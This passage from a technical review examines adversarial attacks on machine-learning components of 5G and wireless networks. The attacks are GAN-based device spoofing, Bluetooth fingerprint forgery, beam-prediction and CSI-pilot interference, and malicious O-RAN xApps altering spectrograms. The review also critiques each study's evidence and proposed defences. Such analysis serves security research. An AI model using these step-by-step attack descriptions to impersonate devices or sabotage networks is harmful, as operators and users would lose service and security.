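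The attack also does not depend on the detector being a neural network. A conventional detector, which compares received power with a threshold, would also report "busy" if someone transmitted on an idle channel. To show a weakness specific to deep learning, the simulation would have needed a conventional detector for comparison, or a disturbance too weak to affect one. It does show how much a 5G system can lose if a long transmission depends on a short, predictable exchange.

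The harm here falls on the 5G operator, which loses capacity. The more dangerous error would be the opposite one, in which a disturbance hides the radar and the gNodeB transmits over it. Sagduyu and colleagues did not simulate that case. (An attacker who transmits during sensing can also corrupt the data on which a detector retrains, which is a form of poisoning.)

### Imitating a phone's signal

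In the second scenario, the gNodeB uses a classifier to recognise a phone by its signal before admitting it to a network slice. An attacker can gain access by creating a signal that the classifier accepts, without disturbing anyone else's transmission. Researchers call this spoofing.

Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, had worked out how to do this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into artificial signals. The discriminator D receives a signal and estimates the probability that it is genuine. In the standard formulation the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

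min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Here x is a genuine signal and E is an average over many examples. The discriminator raises the total by giving genuine signals a high probability and artificial ones a low probability. The generator lowers it by producing signals that the discriminator classifies as genuine.

Shi and colleagues put the two networks in separate radios. The attacker's transmitter holds the generator, and its receiver, ideally close to the target, holds the discriminator. Training goes as follows:

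1. The receiver records transmissions from the legitimate device and from the attacker's transmitter, which marks its own with a flag so that the receiver knows the true source.
2. The receiver trains the discriminator to tell them apart and sends its verdicts back, one bit at a time.
3. The transmitter adjusts the generator to cause more errors, and the cycle repeats.

Because every artificial signal crosses the air before it reaches the discriminator, the generator learns to compensate for the attacker's hardware and radio path. If the attacker's receiver is close to the target, signals arrive at both in similar form, so a signal that fools one is likely to fool the other. The attacker does not need to know the legitimate device's modulation or channel. It also does not need to synchronise with anyone, which removes one of the main obstacles to adding a disturbance over the air.

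In simulation, random signals passed the target's classifier 7.8 percent of the time. Replaying recordings of the legitimate device raised this to 36.2 percent, and using the GAN raised it to 76.2 percent. Replay does worse than the GAN because the recording already carries the effects of the path to the attacker, then picks up those of a second path. The GAN attacker succeeded 88.6 percent of the time with two antennas and 100 percent of the time with four. More antennas at the defender's receiver made spoofing harder.

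The simulated devices were simple, however. The legitimate transmitter was distinguished by its channel and a fixed phase shift at each antenna. Real transmitters have several imperfections that affect the signal in different ways.

Sagduyu and colleagues applied the method to 5G signals generated in software. Their authenticator takes 400 values describing the signal's strength and phase, and they trained it on 500 samples. How often it accepted the GAN's signals depended on the strength of the 5G signal relative to the noise:

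| 5G signal relative to noise | Spoofed signals accepted |
|---|---|
| −3 dB | 60.6% |
| 0 dB | 66.6% |
| +3 dB | 90.0% |

Spoofing probably improves with a stronger signal because the attacker has cleaner examples to learn from.

These rates are hard to interpret because the authenticator had an easy task. The researchers trained it to separate the target phone's 5G signals from randomly generated ones, and it did so without error at all three noise levels. A real network would have to distinguish one phone from another when both send valid 5G signals. A classifier trained to reject only random signals may accept any signal that resembles 5G. If so, an attacker could get in with an ordinary phone, and the GAN's 90 percent success rate would show that it had learned the general form of a 5G signal rather than the features of a particular device. Testing the authenticator with a second legitimate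 phone would have shown whether it could tell the two apart.

An attacker must also do more than fool the classifier to get into a slice. The signal must contain a request that the gNodeB can decode, which the success rates do not measure. 5G also already checks a subscriber's identity with a secret key. An attacker who imitated the waveform perfectly would still have to pass that check, unless the operator had replaced it with the classifier.

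### Refusing genuine phones on purpose

The attacker in this scenario learns which signals the gNodeB accepts by watching which phones it admits. Sagduyu and colleagues propose making that information unreliable by having the gNodeB occasionally refuse a genuine phone on purpose. The refused phone can try again, and the gNodeB never deliberately admits an outsider. The attacker then trains on some wrong labels, so its GAN learns an inaccurate version of a genuine signal.

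Each deliberate refusal inconveniences a legitimate user, so the gNodeB should make as few as possible. For these refusals, it picks the requests that its classifier is most confident are genuine, because a wrong label on a very typical signal should shift the attacker's estimate of the decision boundary more than one on a borderline signal.

They report the following results:

| Share of authentication decisions that are deliberate errors | Spoofed signals accepted |
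|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 1% | 68.2% |
| 2% | 61.8% |
| 5% | 59.4% |
| 10% | 62.0% |
| 20% | 61.0% |

The apparent one-third drop in the attack's success rate from refusing a few phones compares results at different signal-to-noise ratios. The 90.0 percent in the first row is the undefended rate at +3 dB. According to the accompanying text, the test with refusals was run at −3 dB, where the undefended attack succeeded only 60.6 percent of the time.

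There are two possible explanations for these numbers. The whole test may have taken place at +3 dB and the text may have the wrong sign, in which case the defence lowered the success rate from 90 percent to about 60. Or the defended tests may have taken place at −3 dB, as stated, and the first row may come from a different experiment. In that case, the defended results should be compared with 60.6 percent, and the defence had almost no effect. At a refusal rate of 1 percent, the attacker would have done better with the defence than without it. The published figures are compatible with both explanations, so they do not establish that the defence works.

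Even on the favourable reading, about six in ten spoofed signals still get through, and raising the rate of deliberate errors from 2 to 20 percent brings no clear improvement. An attacker who knew about the defence could probably weaken it further by watching several attempts by the same phone and ignoring the occasional refusal, since a refused phone usually gets in on a later attempt. A fair test of the defence should include this kind of adaptive attack.

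Sagduyu and colleagues suggest a similar defence for the shared band, in which the gNodeB would occasionally make a deliberately wrong decision about whether to transmit. This seems acceptable only when the error is to stay silent on a free channel, which reduces throughput somewhat. Transmitting on a busy channel would interfere with the radar the system is meant to protect.

### Device fingerprints on real radios

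The phase shift in the GAN simulations represents a real device's hardware imperfections, which researchers call its radio fingerprint. Recent work has tested attacks on the fingerprints of real sensors and Bluetooth devices, but not of 5G phones.

Ma and colleagues, whose LoRa classifiers misidentified most packets at very low disturbance power, also tried to make every packet appear to come from one chosen device, which took far more power. The convolutional network assigned the chosen label to 21.3 percent of packets at a PSR of −30 dB and 71.6 percent at −25 dB. Reaching 98.9 percent required −5 dB, at which the disturbance has about a third of the signal's power. The very low power levels at which these classifiers make some error are therefore a poor measure of how easily an attacker could impersonate a particular device.

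They also allowed for the time an attacker needs to react. A LoRa packet starts with eight identical preambles. Their simulated attacker used the first two to synchronise, waited up to another millisecond and disturbed only the rest of the packet. This was less effective than disturbing the whole packet but better than transmitting without synchronisation, and extra power made up much of the difference. They included this late start in their test with an unfamiliar model and unfamiliar devices, where the model misidentified 81.7 percent of packets at a PSR of −18 dB. Plain noise at the same PSR caused almost no errors.

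Ma and colleagues made all of these changes in the classifier's input picture, called a spectrogram. Turning a changed spectrogram back into a signal that a radio can transmit is a separate problem. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, addressed it for models that detect drones from spectrograms of radio signals. They optimised the transmitted waveform instead of the spectrogram, and describe this as the first physical attack on such detectors.

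The most thorough test of impersonation comes from Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, who used 31 Bluetooth development boards and two software-defined radios, one as the victim's receiver and one as the attacker's. Instead of searching for a disturbance that fools a classifier, they measured the target's imperfections and reproduced them. Their model of a Bluetooth signal is

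x[n] = (I[n] + jQ[n]) · exp(j(2πf·nT + θ)),

where n counts samples, T is the time between them, and I and Q are the two components of the signal. The target's frequency error f and phase error θ are two of the eight imperfections in the model. The other six change the shapes of I and Q, for instance by making one component slightly stronger than the other.

A neural network estimates the eight values from a recording. Nobody knows the true values for a given board, so the researchers trained the network without them. They fed its estimates and the bits decoded from the recording into the formula, and trained the network to make the rebuilt signal match the recorded one. With the trained network, an attacker can record a target, estimate its eight values and build a new signal that has the same values but carries any message the attacker chooses. An optional last step refines the signal by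 projected gradient descent on a surrogate classifier.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui first fed the forged signals directly into the victim's classifier, which knew twelve devices. More than 97 percent passed as the chosen target, even when the attacker had access to neither the classifier nor the receiver it used. Among older methods, projected gradient descent alone, with a small disturbance, was barely better than guessing. With a disturbance five times larger, it succeeded about 63 percent of the time, but only with full access to the victim's system, and it corrupted 14.63 percent of the message's bits. A generative method from 2025 performed very well with full access but failed without it.

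Impersonation became less reliable as the classifier had to distinguish more devices, because more of them had similar imperfections. With all 31 boards, the success rate fell to between 39.6 and 50.3 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random guessing. These similarities also make it harder for the classifier to recognise legitimate devices, so a network with more devices is not necessarily safer.

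They then transmitted the forged signals from distances of 1.5 to 7 metres, in one case with a metal reflector blocking the direct path. Imperfections in the attacker's radio, including a frequency error of about 870 Hz, distort the forgery. Measuring these imperfections and correcting for them in advance raised success by up to 20 percent and brought it close to the level achieved without transmission. Success fell as the received signal weakened. The correction may be harder outside the laboratory, since the frequency error depends on the oscillators in both radios and a real attacker could not take measurements at the victim's receiver.

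The choice of input clearly affected how well the classifiers resisted attack. Those that took in raw samples were among the easiest to fool. The most resistant ones used the phase derivative, which is the change in the signal's phase from one sample to the next. These were also the most accurate at recognising legitimate devices when the location or channel changed. However, the attacker's surrogate always used raw samples. An attacker who knew that the victim used phase derivatives could train a surrogate on them too, which might reduce the advantage.

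Hiding which part of the transmission the classifier examines helped less. When the attacker estimated the imperfections from the first half of a recording and the classifier used only the second half, the attack's average success dropped by 8.5 to 13.7 percent.

The percentages would not carry over directly to 5G. A phone continually adjusts its carrier frequency to match the gNodeB's, which removes much of the frequency error that helps to tell Bluetooth devices apart. That could make 5G fingerprints harder to forge, but it would also make them harder to recognise. The underlying problem affects any radio, because a device reveals its fingerprint to everyone in range each time it transmits. A gNodeB could reasonably use a fingerprint as an extra check on a phone that has already proved it holds the right key, but not as a substitute for the key.

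## Attacks on beam selection and channel feedback

Beam prediction and CSI compression both help a gNodeB aim its signal at a phone, and an attacker can interfere with the measurements that either model takes as input.

### Predicting the best of 24 beams from 12

At millimetre-wave frequencies, signals weaken quickly with distance, so the gNodeB uses narrow beams and has to find the right one for each phone. The first 5G standard allows it to sweep up to 64 beams in 5 milliseconds and repeat the sweep every 5 to 20 milliseconds, but the channel to a moving phone can change faster than that. In *Fast Initial Access with Deep Learning for Beam Prediction*, Cousik, Shah and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a model to predict the right beam from fewer measurements.

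In the simulation, 24 beams, each about 15 degrees wide, surround the gNodeB. Every beam leaks some energy outside its main direction, so the pattern of signal strengths across a few beams depends on the phone's angle. With a clear line of sight, the model picked the right beam with nearly 100 percent accuracy from measurements of six beams. A conventional sweep of the same six beams was right 24 percent of the time, because it can only pick a beam it has measured. The model was less accurate when obstacles blocked the direct path.

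In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction in 5G*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) attacked a model that takes the strengths of 12 beams and predicts the best of 24. They generated one million phone positions in a 50-by-50-metre square centred on the gNodeB, all with line-of-sight channels.

Their first attack is untargeted, so any error counts as success. It combines the fast gradient method with a bisection search for the weakest perturbation that causes an error, much like Sadeghi and Larsson's attack on modulation classifiers.

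A neighbouring beam may still serve the phone fairly well, so Kim and colleagues also designed a k-worst-beam attack. The attacker ranks the 24 beams by strength and looks for a disturbance that makes the model choose the weakest. If that fails within the power limit, the attacker tries the second weakest, and so on up to the kth weakest. The researchers tested k = 4, 8 and 12.

They compared both attacks with Gaussian noise and with a uniform disturbance that adds the same amount to all 12 readings. The PSR here is the ratio of the total change in the readings to the signal strength at the phone. Between −40 and −20 dB, the any-error attack reduced accuracy much more than either kind of noise. At higher ratios, the attack and the two kinds of noise were about equally harmful. A narrow advantage is expected because the linear formula predicts an advantage of only about 11 dB for 12 inputs.

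For the k-worst-beam attack, the model counted as correct whenever it chose one of the 24 − k best beams. Its accuracy levelled off at around 50 percent under both kinds of noise. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time when k is 12 and 83 percent when k is 4, so the attack's results need a different baseline for each k. The attack succeeded more often as k grew, since more beams then counted as a success.

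### Whether interference could change the readings this way

Kim and colleagues placed the attacker at a random position in the square, but they added the disturbance directly to the readings. A real attacker would have to change the readings by transmitting. If a beam's pilot arrives with amplitude a and the interference with amplitude b, the phone measures the power

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2|a||b| cos φ,

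where φ is the phase angle between them. If φ varies during the measurement, the last term averages to zero and interference can only raise a reading. The gradient will generally call for raising some readings and lowering others, and nothing in the published algorithm excludes decreases. To lower a reading, the interference has to arrive in opposite phase to the pilot, which requires very precise synchronisation.

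The gNodeB sends its beams in separate time slots, so an attacker who can only add power, but who knows the schedule, could still add more in some slots than in others. Kim and colleagues did not test this restricted attack. The easiest signal to transmit is a constant one, which adds roughly the same power in every slot. This is close to the uniform disturbance, one of the two weak baselines.

The changes are also tiny. At a PSR of −20 dB, they total a hundredth of the signal's strength, and raising one reading by a hundredth changes it by 0.04 dB. Kim and colleagues note that the attack works even with fluctuations too small for typical hardware to resolve. The change can be large relative to a weak beam, though, since a hundredth of the strongest beam's power doubles the reading of a beam that is 20 dB weaker. Testing the attack on rounded, noisy readings would show how much of its effect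 remains.

The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters and the exact strengths of all 24 beams at the phone, although the phone measures only 12. When Kim and colleagues gave the attacker only those 12 readings and had it rank the beams by the model's scores, the k-worst-beam attack became weaker, because the model learned to find the best beam and its ranking of the rest is unreliable.

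An attacker would struggle to get even 12 readings in time, because the full set exists only once the sweep is over, when it is too late to interfere with it. The attacker would have to use readings from an earlier sweep or predict them from the phone's position. Prediction is plausible with a clear line of sight, where the readings depend mostly on angle and distance, but nobody has shown that a disturbance computed from rough predictions still works. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model is fragile, but it does little to show that an outsider could exploit this.

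*The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation* (2022) reports that a model that predicts beamforming vectors was similarly vulnerable, and that adversarial retraining and defensive distillation reduced this vulnerability.

### Beam prediction from a camera

A gNodeB could also use camera images to choose a beam. In *Security Risks in Vision-Based Beam Prediction*, Raha, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which a camera at the base station photographs the road and a neural network maps each picture to a beam. Their attacker can alter the camera feed before it reaches the neural network, but has no access to the model or to any record of which beam was correct for which picture.

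The attacker gets around the missing labels by using position as a substitute. Each beam covers a fixed sector, so a car at the left of the picture nearly always gets a beam that points left. The attack, called the Spatial Proxy Attack, has three stages:

1. An ordinary object detector finds the vehicles in each picture. The attacker picks one at random, and the label is the vertical strip of the picture that contains its centre.
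2. The attacker trains a surrogate model to predict the strip from the picture.
3. The attacker averages the surrogate's gradients over many pictures, in the direction that lowers the score of its preferred answer, and changes every pixel by a small amount ε with the sign of that average.

The attacker adds a single universal perturbation to every picture, and therefore does not have to download, analyse and replace each one before the gNodeB uses it.

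Attacking the camera feed avoids two assumptions that made the attack on signal strengths hard to believe, but it requires the attacker to break into the feed. An attacker with that access could also freeze the video or replay yesterday's footage, so adding a faint pattern is useful mainly for avoiding notice. Authenticating the feed would stop all three attacks.

Raha and colleagues also added a module that filters irrelevant features out of the network's internal representation. Their preprint reports a gain of up to 41.31 percent in accuracy under attack. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 37.32 percent in its summary of the journal version.

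### How a phone describes its channel

Choosing from a list of beams aims the signal only coarsely, and more precise beamforming needs CSI. Many networks use frequency-division duplexing, which means they transmit and receive on different frequencies. In these networks, the gNodeB cannot work out the downlink channel from the phone's transmissions, so it depends on the phone's report.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated the whole chain for a gNodeB with 32 antennas and a phone with one:

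1. **Pilots.** The gNodeB sends known symbols on 1,024 subcarriers. Each antenna has 32 subcarriers to itself, so the phone can tell the antennas apart.
2. **Estimate.** The phone works out the channel from the pilots it received, weighting them against statistics of typical channels.
3. **Encoder.** A neural network on the phone compresses the estimate, which consists of 864 complex numbers, into 104 real ones.
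4. **Quantiser.** The phone rounds each of the 104 numbers to one of four levels, which takes two bits, so the report is 208 bits long.
5. **Delivery.** The phone sends the bits with error-correction coding and a checksum, and sends them again if the checksum fails.
6. **Decoder.** A neural network at the gNodeB rebuilds the channel from the bits.
7. **Precoder.** The gNodeB sets the strength and phase of each antenna so that their signals add up at the phone.

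Like encryption, the checksum protects only the bits. If an attacker disturbs the pilots, the gNodeB receives an accurate copy of a corrupted estimate.

The estimator makes the effect easy to write down. It computes

ĥ = μ + K(y − Bμ),

where y holds the received pilots, μ is the average channel, B describes the pilots and K is a fixed matrix of weights. Interference that arrives as j changes y to y + j, so it changes the estimate by exactly Kj, whatever the true channel is. What happens to that error afterwards depends on the encoder, quantiser and decoder, which are not linear.

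### Attacking the pilots

Zhai and colleagues gave their attacker 32 antennas, timing and frequency synchronisation with the pilots, and full knowledge of the estimator, encoder, quantiser and decoder. The attacker did not know the phone's current channel. It knew the statistics of its own channel to the phone, such as the average strength and the direction of the direct path, but not that channel's current state.

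As in the attack by Bahramali and colleagues, a generator turns random numbers into a disturbance. Here it also has a trainable template, one value for each antenna and subcarrier, which it adds to its output before scaling the total to the energy limit. Training draws new channels and noise at every step and adjusts the generator to maximise the error in the channel that the gNodeB rebuilds. They measured this error as

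NMSE = average of ‖H − Ĥ‖² / ‖H‖²,

the normalised mean squared error, where H is the true channel and Ĥ the rebuilt one. A decoder that always output zeros would score exactly 1, or 0 dB.

The following results are for a PSR of −4 dB and a direct path that carries ten times as much power as the scattered ones. The data rate, in bits per second per hertz, is what the gNodeB could achieve by aiming with the rebuilt channel.

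| Interference | NMSE in dB | NMSE, linear | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10.83 | 0.083 | 3.290 |
| Copy of the pilots | −10.79 | 0.083 | 3.289 |
| Gaussian noise | −10.31 | 0.093 | 3.277 |
| Noise aimed at the phone | −4.45 | 0.36 | 2.988 |
| Fixed pattern, optimised against the estimator | −1.82 | 0.66 | 2.662 |
| Fixed pattern, optimised against the whole chain | 0.62 | 1.15 | 2.421 |
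| Generator, optimised against the whole chain | 0.84 | 1.21 | 2.429 |

The generator causes about 13 times as much error as Gaussian noise, 1.21 against 0.093. The gNodeB would get a smaller squared error by ignoring the report and assuming a channel of zero. The report still contains useful information about the channel's direction. Zhai and colleagues measured how well the direction of the rebuilt channel matches that of the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score fell from 0.921 to 0.485. A random direction for 32 antennas would score about 0.03. The data rate fell by 26 percent, which is a serious loss, but the link still works.

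The comparison with Gaussian noise overstates how much of this is due to the neural networks, because the noise is not aimed at the phone. An attacker with 32 antennas can aim its interference, which with these settings multiplies the average power reaching the phone by about 29. The PSR compares transmitted energies, so it leaves out this gain. Interference sent with 0.4 times the pilots' energy arrives with roughly 12 times their energy if it is aimed, but only 0.4 times if it is not. Aimed noise is therefore the fairer baseline, and Zhai and colleagues found that it reached the phone with nearly the same energy as the generator's signal. The generator's advantage is 5.3 dB over aimed noise, compared with 11 dB over unaimed noise.

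In the table, a pattern optimised only against the estimator, a conventional linear method, reaches −1.82 dB without using the neural networks. Optimising the same kind of pattern through the encoder and decoder adds another 2.4 dB. This additional damage depends on knowing the networks, and it is much smaller than the headline difference.

Optimising against the wrong stage can also mislead an attacker. The pattern aimed at the estimator did more harm to the phone's own estimate than the pattern aimed at the whole chain (an error of 5.63 dB against 2.89 dB), but less harm at the gNodeB. The encoder and decoder learned from real channels, so they probably discard errors that do not resemble a real channel. The same effect appears with aimed noise, whose error fell from −2.73 dB at the phone to −4.45 dB after compression.

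An interfering signal 12 times as strong as the pilots should be easy to detect, but the simulated phone does not check for interference, and its estimator uses a noise level fixed in advance. A phone that measured the noise and interference around each pilot might give the corrupted pilots less weight or flag the report as unreliable. The simulation also does not include a conventional codebook, so it does not show whether the neural version is more or less fragile than the method it would replace.

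### How much the attacker's own channel matters

Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker direct path and with none. They also trained generators for attackers who know their exact current channel to the phone. All the results are at −4 dB, on the same ten channels for each condition:

| Attacker's path to the phone | Knows statistics only | Knows exact channel |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path 10 dB above scattered ones | 0.82 dB | 1.27 dB |
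| Direct path 4 dB above scattered ones | −0.25 dB | 1.35 dB |
| No direct path | −8.59 dB | 1.27 dB |

Most of this pattern is explained by how well the attacker can aim its beam. A direct path comes from the same direction every time, so an attacker can aim along it using only channel statistics. Without a direct path, the best way to aim changes from one channel to the next, and an attack based only on statistics loses nearly all its effect. An attacker who knows the exact channel can aim again for each one and does about as much harm as in the other two cases.

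A mismatch in the strength of the direct path mattered less. A generator trained for a direct path 2 dB above the scattered ones reached 2.04 dB on the 10 dB channel at a PSR of −2 dB, compared with 2.83 dB for one trained on that channel. But the direction of the direct path stayed the same in this test. An attacker would have to locate the phone and track it as it moves, which is probably harder than estimating the direct path's strength.

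### Training the encoder and decoder on corrupted pilots

As a defence, Zhai and colleagues used what they call alternating adversarial training. For each batch of channels, the generator takes two steps to increase the reconstruction error, then the encoder and decoder take one step to reduce it. Their loss weights clean and attacked pilots equally. The estimator does not change.

They then froze the defended networks and trained a new generator against them. With a strong direct path and a PSR of −4 dB, the defended networks' error was −3.55 dB under the old generator's attack and −2.31 dB under the new one's. Testing only the old attack would have understated the error by 1.24 dB. The table gives the results against retrained generators, with errors on the linear scale.

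| Direct path | PSR | Error, undefended | Error, defended | Reduction | Data rate, undefended to defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | −4 dB | 1.214 | 0.587 | 3.15 dB | 2.429 to 2.586 |
| 10 dB | 0 dB | 2.912 | 1.368 | 3.28 dB | 1.684 to 2.251 |
| 4 dB | −4 dB | 0.956 | 0.534 | 2.53 dB | 2.527 to 2.555 |
| 4 dB | 0 dB | 2.428 | 1.014 | 3.79 dB | 1.822 to 2.294 |
| None | −4 dB | 0.145 | 0.083 | 2.40 dB | 3.217 to 3.293 |
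| None | 0 dB | 0.223 | 0.121 | 2.65 dB | 3.144 to 3.244 |

The error falls by 2.40 to 3.79 dB, which roughly halves it, but users' data rates improve less evenly. In the first row, the attack had lowered the data rate by 0.86 bits per second per hertz, and the defence restores 0.16 of that. In the third row, the error falls by 44 percent and the data rate rises by 1 percent. Some of the undefended figures are also uncertain. For example, the error of 2.912 is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 1.88.

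The gap between error and data rate becomes a direct conflict when the weight on clean pilots changes. Zhai and colleagues compared equal weights with training on attacked pilots alone, for the strong direct path at 0 dB:

| Training | Error under attack | Data rate under attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked pilots only | −0.72 dB | 1.871 | −5.89 dB |
| Clean and attacked pilots equally | 1.31 dB | 2.266 | −12.70 dB |

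Training only on attacked pilots gives the lower reconstruction error but the worse beam. One likely reason is that when a decoder can't estimate the channel accurately, it can still reduce its squared error by shrinking its output towards zero, without improving the output's direction. An engineer who tuned the defence by reconstruction error would therefore choose the version that gives users worse beams, both under attack and in normal operation.

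Even with equal weights, the defence can reduce accuracy somewhat when there is no attack. In the comparison at −4 dB, the error without an attack was −10.29 dB for the defended networks and −12.28 dB for networks given the same amount of further training on clean pilots. When the attacker had no direct path, the defence barely increased this error.

Simpler training methods helped much less. In the same comparison at −4 dB, the error under attack was 2.46 dB with clean training, 2.32 dB with Gaussian noise added to the pilots during training, and 1.15 dB with training against one fixed generator. Alternating training reduced it to −2.25 dB, so most of the benefit came from updating the attack as the networks learned.

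All of these gains assume that the defender knew which attack to prepare for. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate encoder-decoder pair for each combination of attacker channel and power. A real network would have to choose one or a few of these pairs without knowing an attacker's location or transmit power.

### Attacks at other points in the chain

Earlier studies attacked the feedback process at later stages. In *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020) formulated a disturbance to the encoder's input but tested attacks on the feedback itself. In their system, the phone sends the encoder's output as analogue values rather than bits, so interference on the uplink adds directly to the compressed channel information. They found that a white-box disturbance was highly destructive.

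A digital report does not have that vulnerability. If interference on the uplink makes the bits unrecoverable, the checksum fails and the phone sends them again. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, which found attacks on the link between encoder and decoder ineffective under the conditions it considered. Strong jamming could still block the report, but the gNodeB would detect that it was missing. Zhai and colleagues therefore attack the pilots instead, which have no such check.

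An attacker can also falsify the feedback report. *WHACK* (Meneghello, Restuccia and Rossi, 2024) presents a prototype attack that poisons the compressed feedback a multi-user MIMO transmitter relies on.

None of the attacks on neural CSI feedback described here used a live 5G link, but interfering with channel measurements works on real phones. Dino, in *From Passive Sniffing to Active Signal Injection*, transmitted noise during the silent intervals that phones use to measure interference, and the altered reports made the network send fewer parallel data streams. The attack involved no neural network and did not require breaking encryption.

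## Attacks on models that manage the network: O-RAN applications, slicing and traffic control

Models in an O-RAN controller get their input from a database that other software can read and sometimes change. The attacker's main difficulty is getting write access to this database. An attacker who has it can set the model's exact input, which avoids the channel, timing and phase problems that weaken over-the-air attacks.

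### From measurement to decision

O-RAN has two controllers. The near-real-time controller runs applications called xApps and makes decisions in 10 milliseconds to one second. The non-real-time controller runs slower applications, called rApps, which handle problems such as when to switch off cells to save power.

Three studies tested attacks on an xApp that detects interference. Chiejina and colleagues, who ran the second study, describe its control loop:

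1. The gNodeB keeps recent radio samples in a buffer, and the controller requests the last 10 milliseconds of them.
2. A processing service converts the samples into a spectrogram.
3. The service stores the spectrogram in a database that the xApps share.
4. The xApp fetches the latest spectrogram, and its model classifies it as clean or jammed.
5. The controller passes the decision to the gNodeB. If the signal is clean, the gNodeB uses the highest modulation and coding setting it can. If it is jammed, the gNodeB adapts the setting to the conditions.

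A malicious xApp overwrites the stored spectrogram between steps 3 and 4. Missing a jammer does more harm than raising a false alarm, because the phone keeps packing its bits densely and many blocks of data arrive damaged. A false alarm only makes the gNodeB adapt its setting, which conventional link adaptation does anyway.

### Three attacks on the interference detector

*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gave the first demonstration of such attacks. The model identified the type of interference from a scalogram, a picture similar to a spectrogram. Before the attack, it was 98.5 percent accurate on a public dataset with four classes and 99.9 percent accurate on simulated 5G signals with three. The malicious xApp had access to the model's parameters and could change the database. On the simulated signals, PGD reduced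 accuracy to zero with ε, the limit on the change to each input value, set to only 0.04.

The xApp and database were real software, but the gNodeB and its users were simulated in MATLAB. Network capacity fell under attack. The model often mistook other signals for a chirp, a type of interference that sweeps across frequencies. The gNodeB responded by changing the modulation, which increased bit losses. Sapavath and colleagues did not measure whether the malicious xApp could finish its calculation within the one-second limit.

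Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built a small over-the-air network with a base station, a phone and a jammer. They tested one model that uses spectrograms and another that uses performance counters. The counters were signal quality, data rate, block error rate, and the modulation and coding setting, each over 15 time windows. The malicious xApp had full knowledge of the model it attacked.

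| Input | Values per input | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.1 | Same attack strength, with distillation | Time for whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 16,384 | 98% | 0% | 96% | 545.7 ms |
| Counters | 60 | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% | 55.8 ms |

They attribute the spectrogram model's greater vulnerability to its larger input, which agrees with the linear argument that an attacker's advantage grows with the number of input values. The attack's stated aim was to make jammed signals look clean, but a model that labeled every signal clean would still be right about the clean ones. The 0 percent accuracy therefore means that either the test contained only jammed signals or the attack also made clean signals look jammed.

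In the network test, the phone sent data for 90 seconds without interference and 90 seconds with it. The attacks clearly reduced throughput and increased block errors. The one-step attack did slightly more harm than five-step PGD, although extra steps usually make a disturbance stronger. Chiejina and colleagues explain that PGD takes longer to change the newest database entry. The attacker therefore has to change the entry before the xApp reads it, which can be well before the one-second limit. The attacker also needs an active jammer, because the attack works by hiding interference.

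*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the model. A malicious xApp collects spectrograms and the target model's decisions about them, then trains a surrogate on these pairs. It uses the surrogate to compute either a disturbance tailored to each spectrogram or a universal one. The table shows the target's accuracy under one-step attacks computed on five surrogates, with ε at 0.5.

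| Surrogate | Agreement with target | Accuracy under tailored attack | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as target | 98.9% | 1.7% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 22.1% | 37.3% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 25.8% | 76.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 38.2% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 47.2% | 72.0% |

A surrogate that copies the target's decisions more closely does not always produce a stronger attack. A ResNet50 surrogate matched the target's decisions on 98.8 percent of inputs, but its universal perturbation did less harm than the one from a single-layer network that matched them on 62.3 percent.

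Tailored attacks are stronger at the same ε, but they are too slow for this controller. Computing one disturbance took 1.4 seconds on MobileNetV2 and 4 seconds on DenseNet121, so the attacker would miss 64.5 and 87.5 percent of spectrograms. A universal disturbance avoids this delay. In the over-the-air test, one from MobileNetV2 made the xApp miss the jammer, which lowered throughput and raised block errors. The tailored attack had an inconsistent effect because it often came too late.

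These universal perturbations were much larger than the changes in the 2024 study. With ε at 0.1, the one generated from DenseNet121 still left the target 98.8 percent accurate. The attack was therefore much less effective when the attacker lacked knowledge of the model and time to compute a perturbation for each input.

None of the three studies compared its attack with random changes of the same size. They also left out a simpler attack, in which the malicious xApp replaces a jammed spectrogram with an old clean one. This replacement needs no surrogate model or gradients, and it would deceive even a perfectly robust model. As with the camera feed used for beam prediction, keeping the disturbance small helps the attacker mainly if something checks the data for cruder tampering.

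### Switching off cells at the busiest time

Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an rApp that saves power. In each sector, one cell provides basic coverage and two others add capacity. The model takes the share of radio resources in use in these and neighbouring cells, and decides which capacity cells to switch on or off. The researchers trained and attacked it with 40 days of data from a real city network, recorded every 15 minutes.

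The attack used a universal perturbation designed to cause one particular decision. With ε at 0.5 and MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, it produced the chosen decision 68.8 percent of the time and some wrong decision 90.0 percent of the time. With DenseNet121, the best surrogate for universal attacks on the interference detector, it produced the chosen decision only 32.4 percent of the time. In an emulated network, the attack switched off two of six capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the coverage cell, and throughput dropped sharply.

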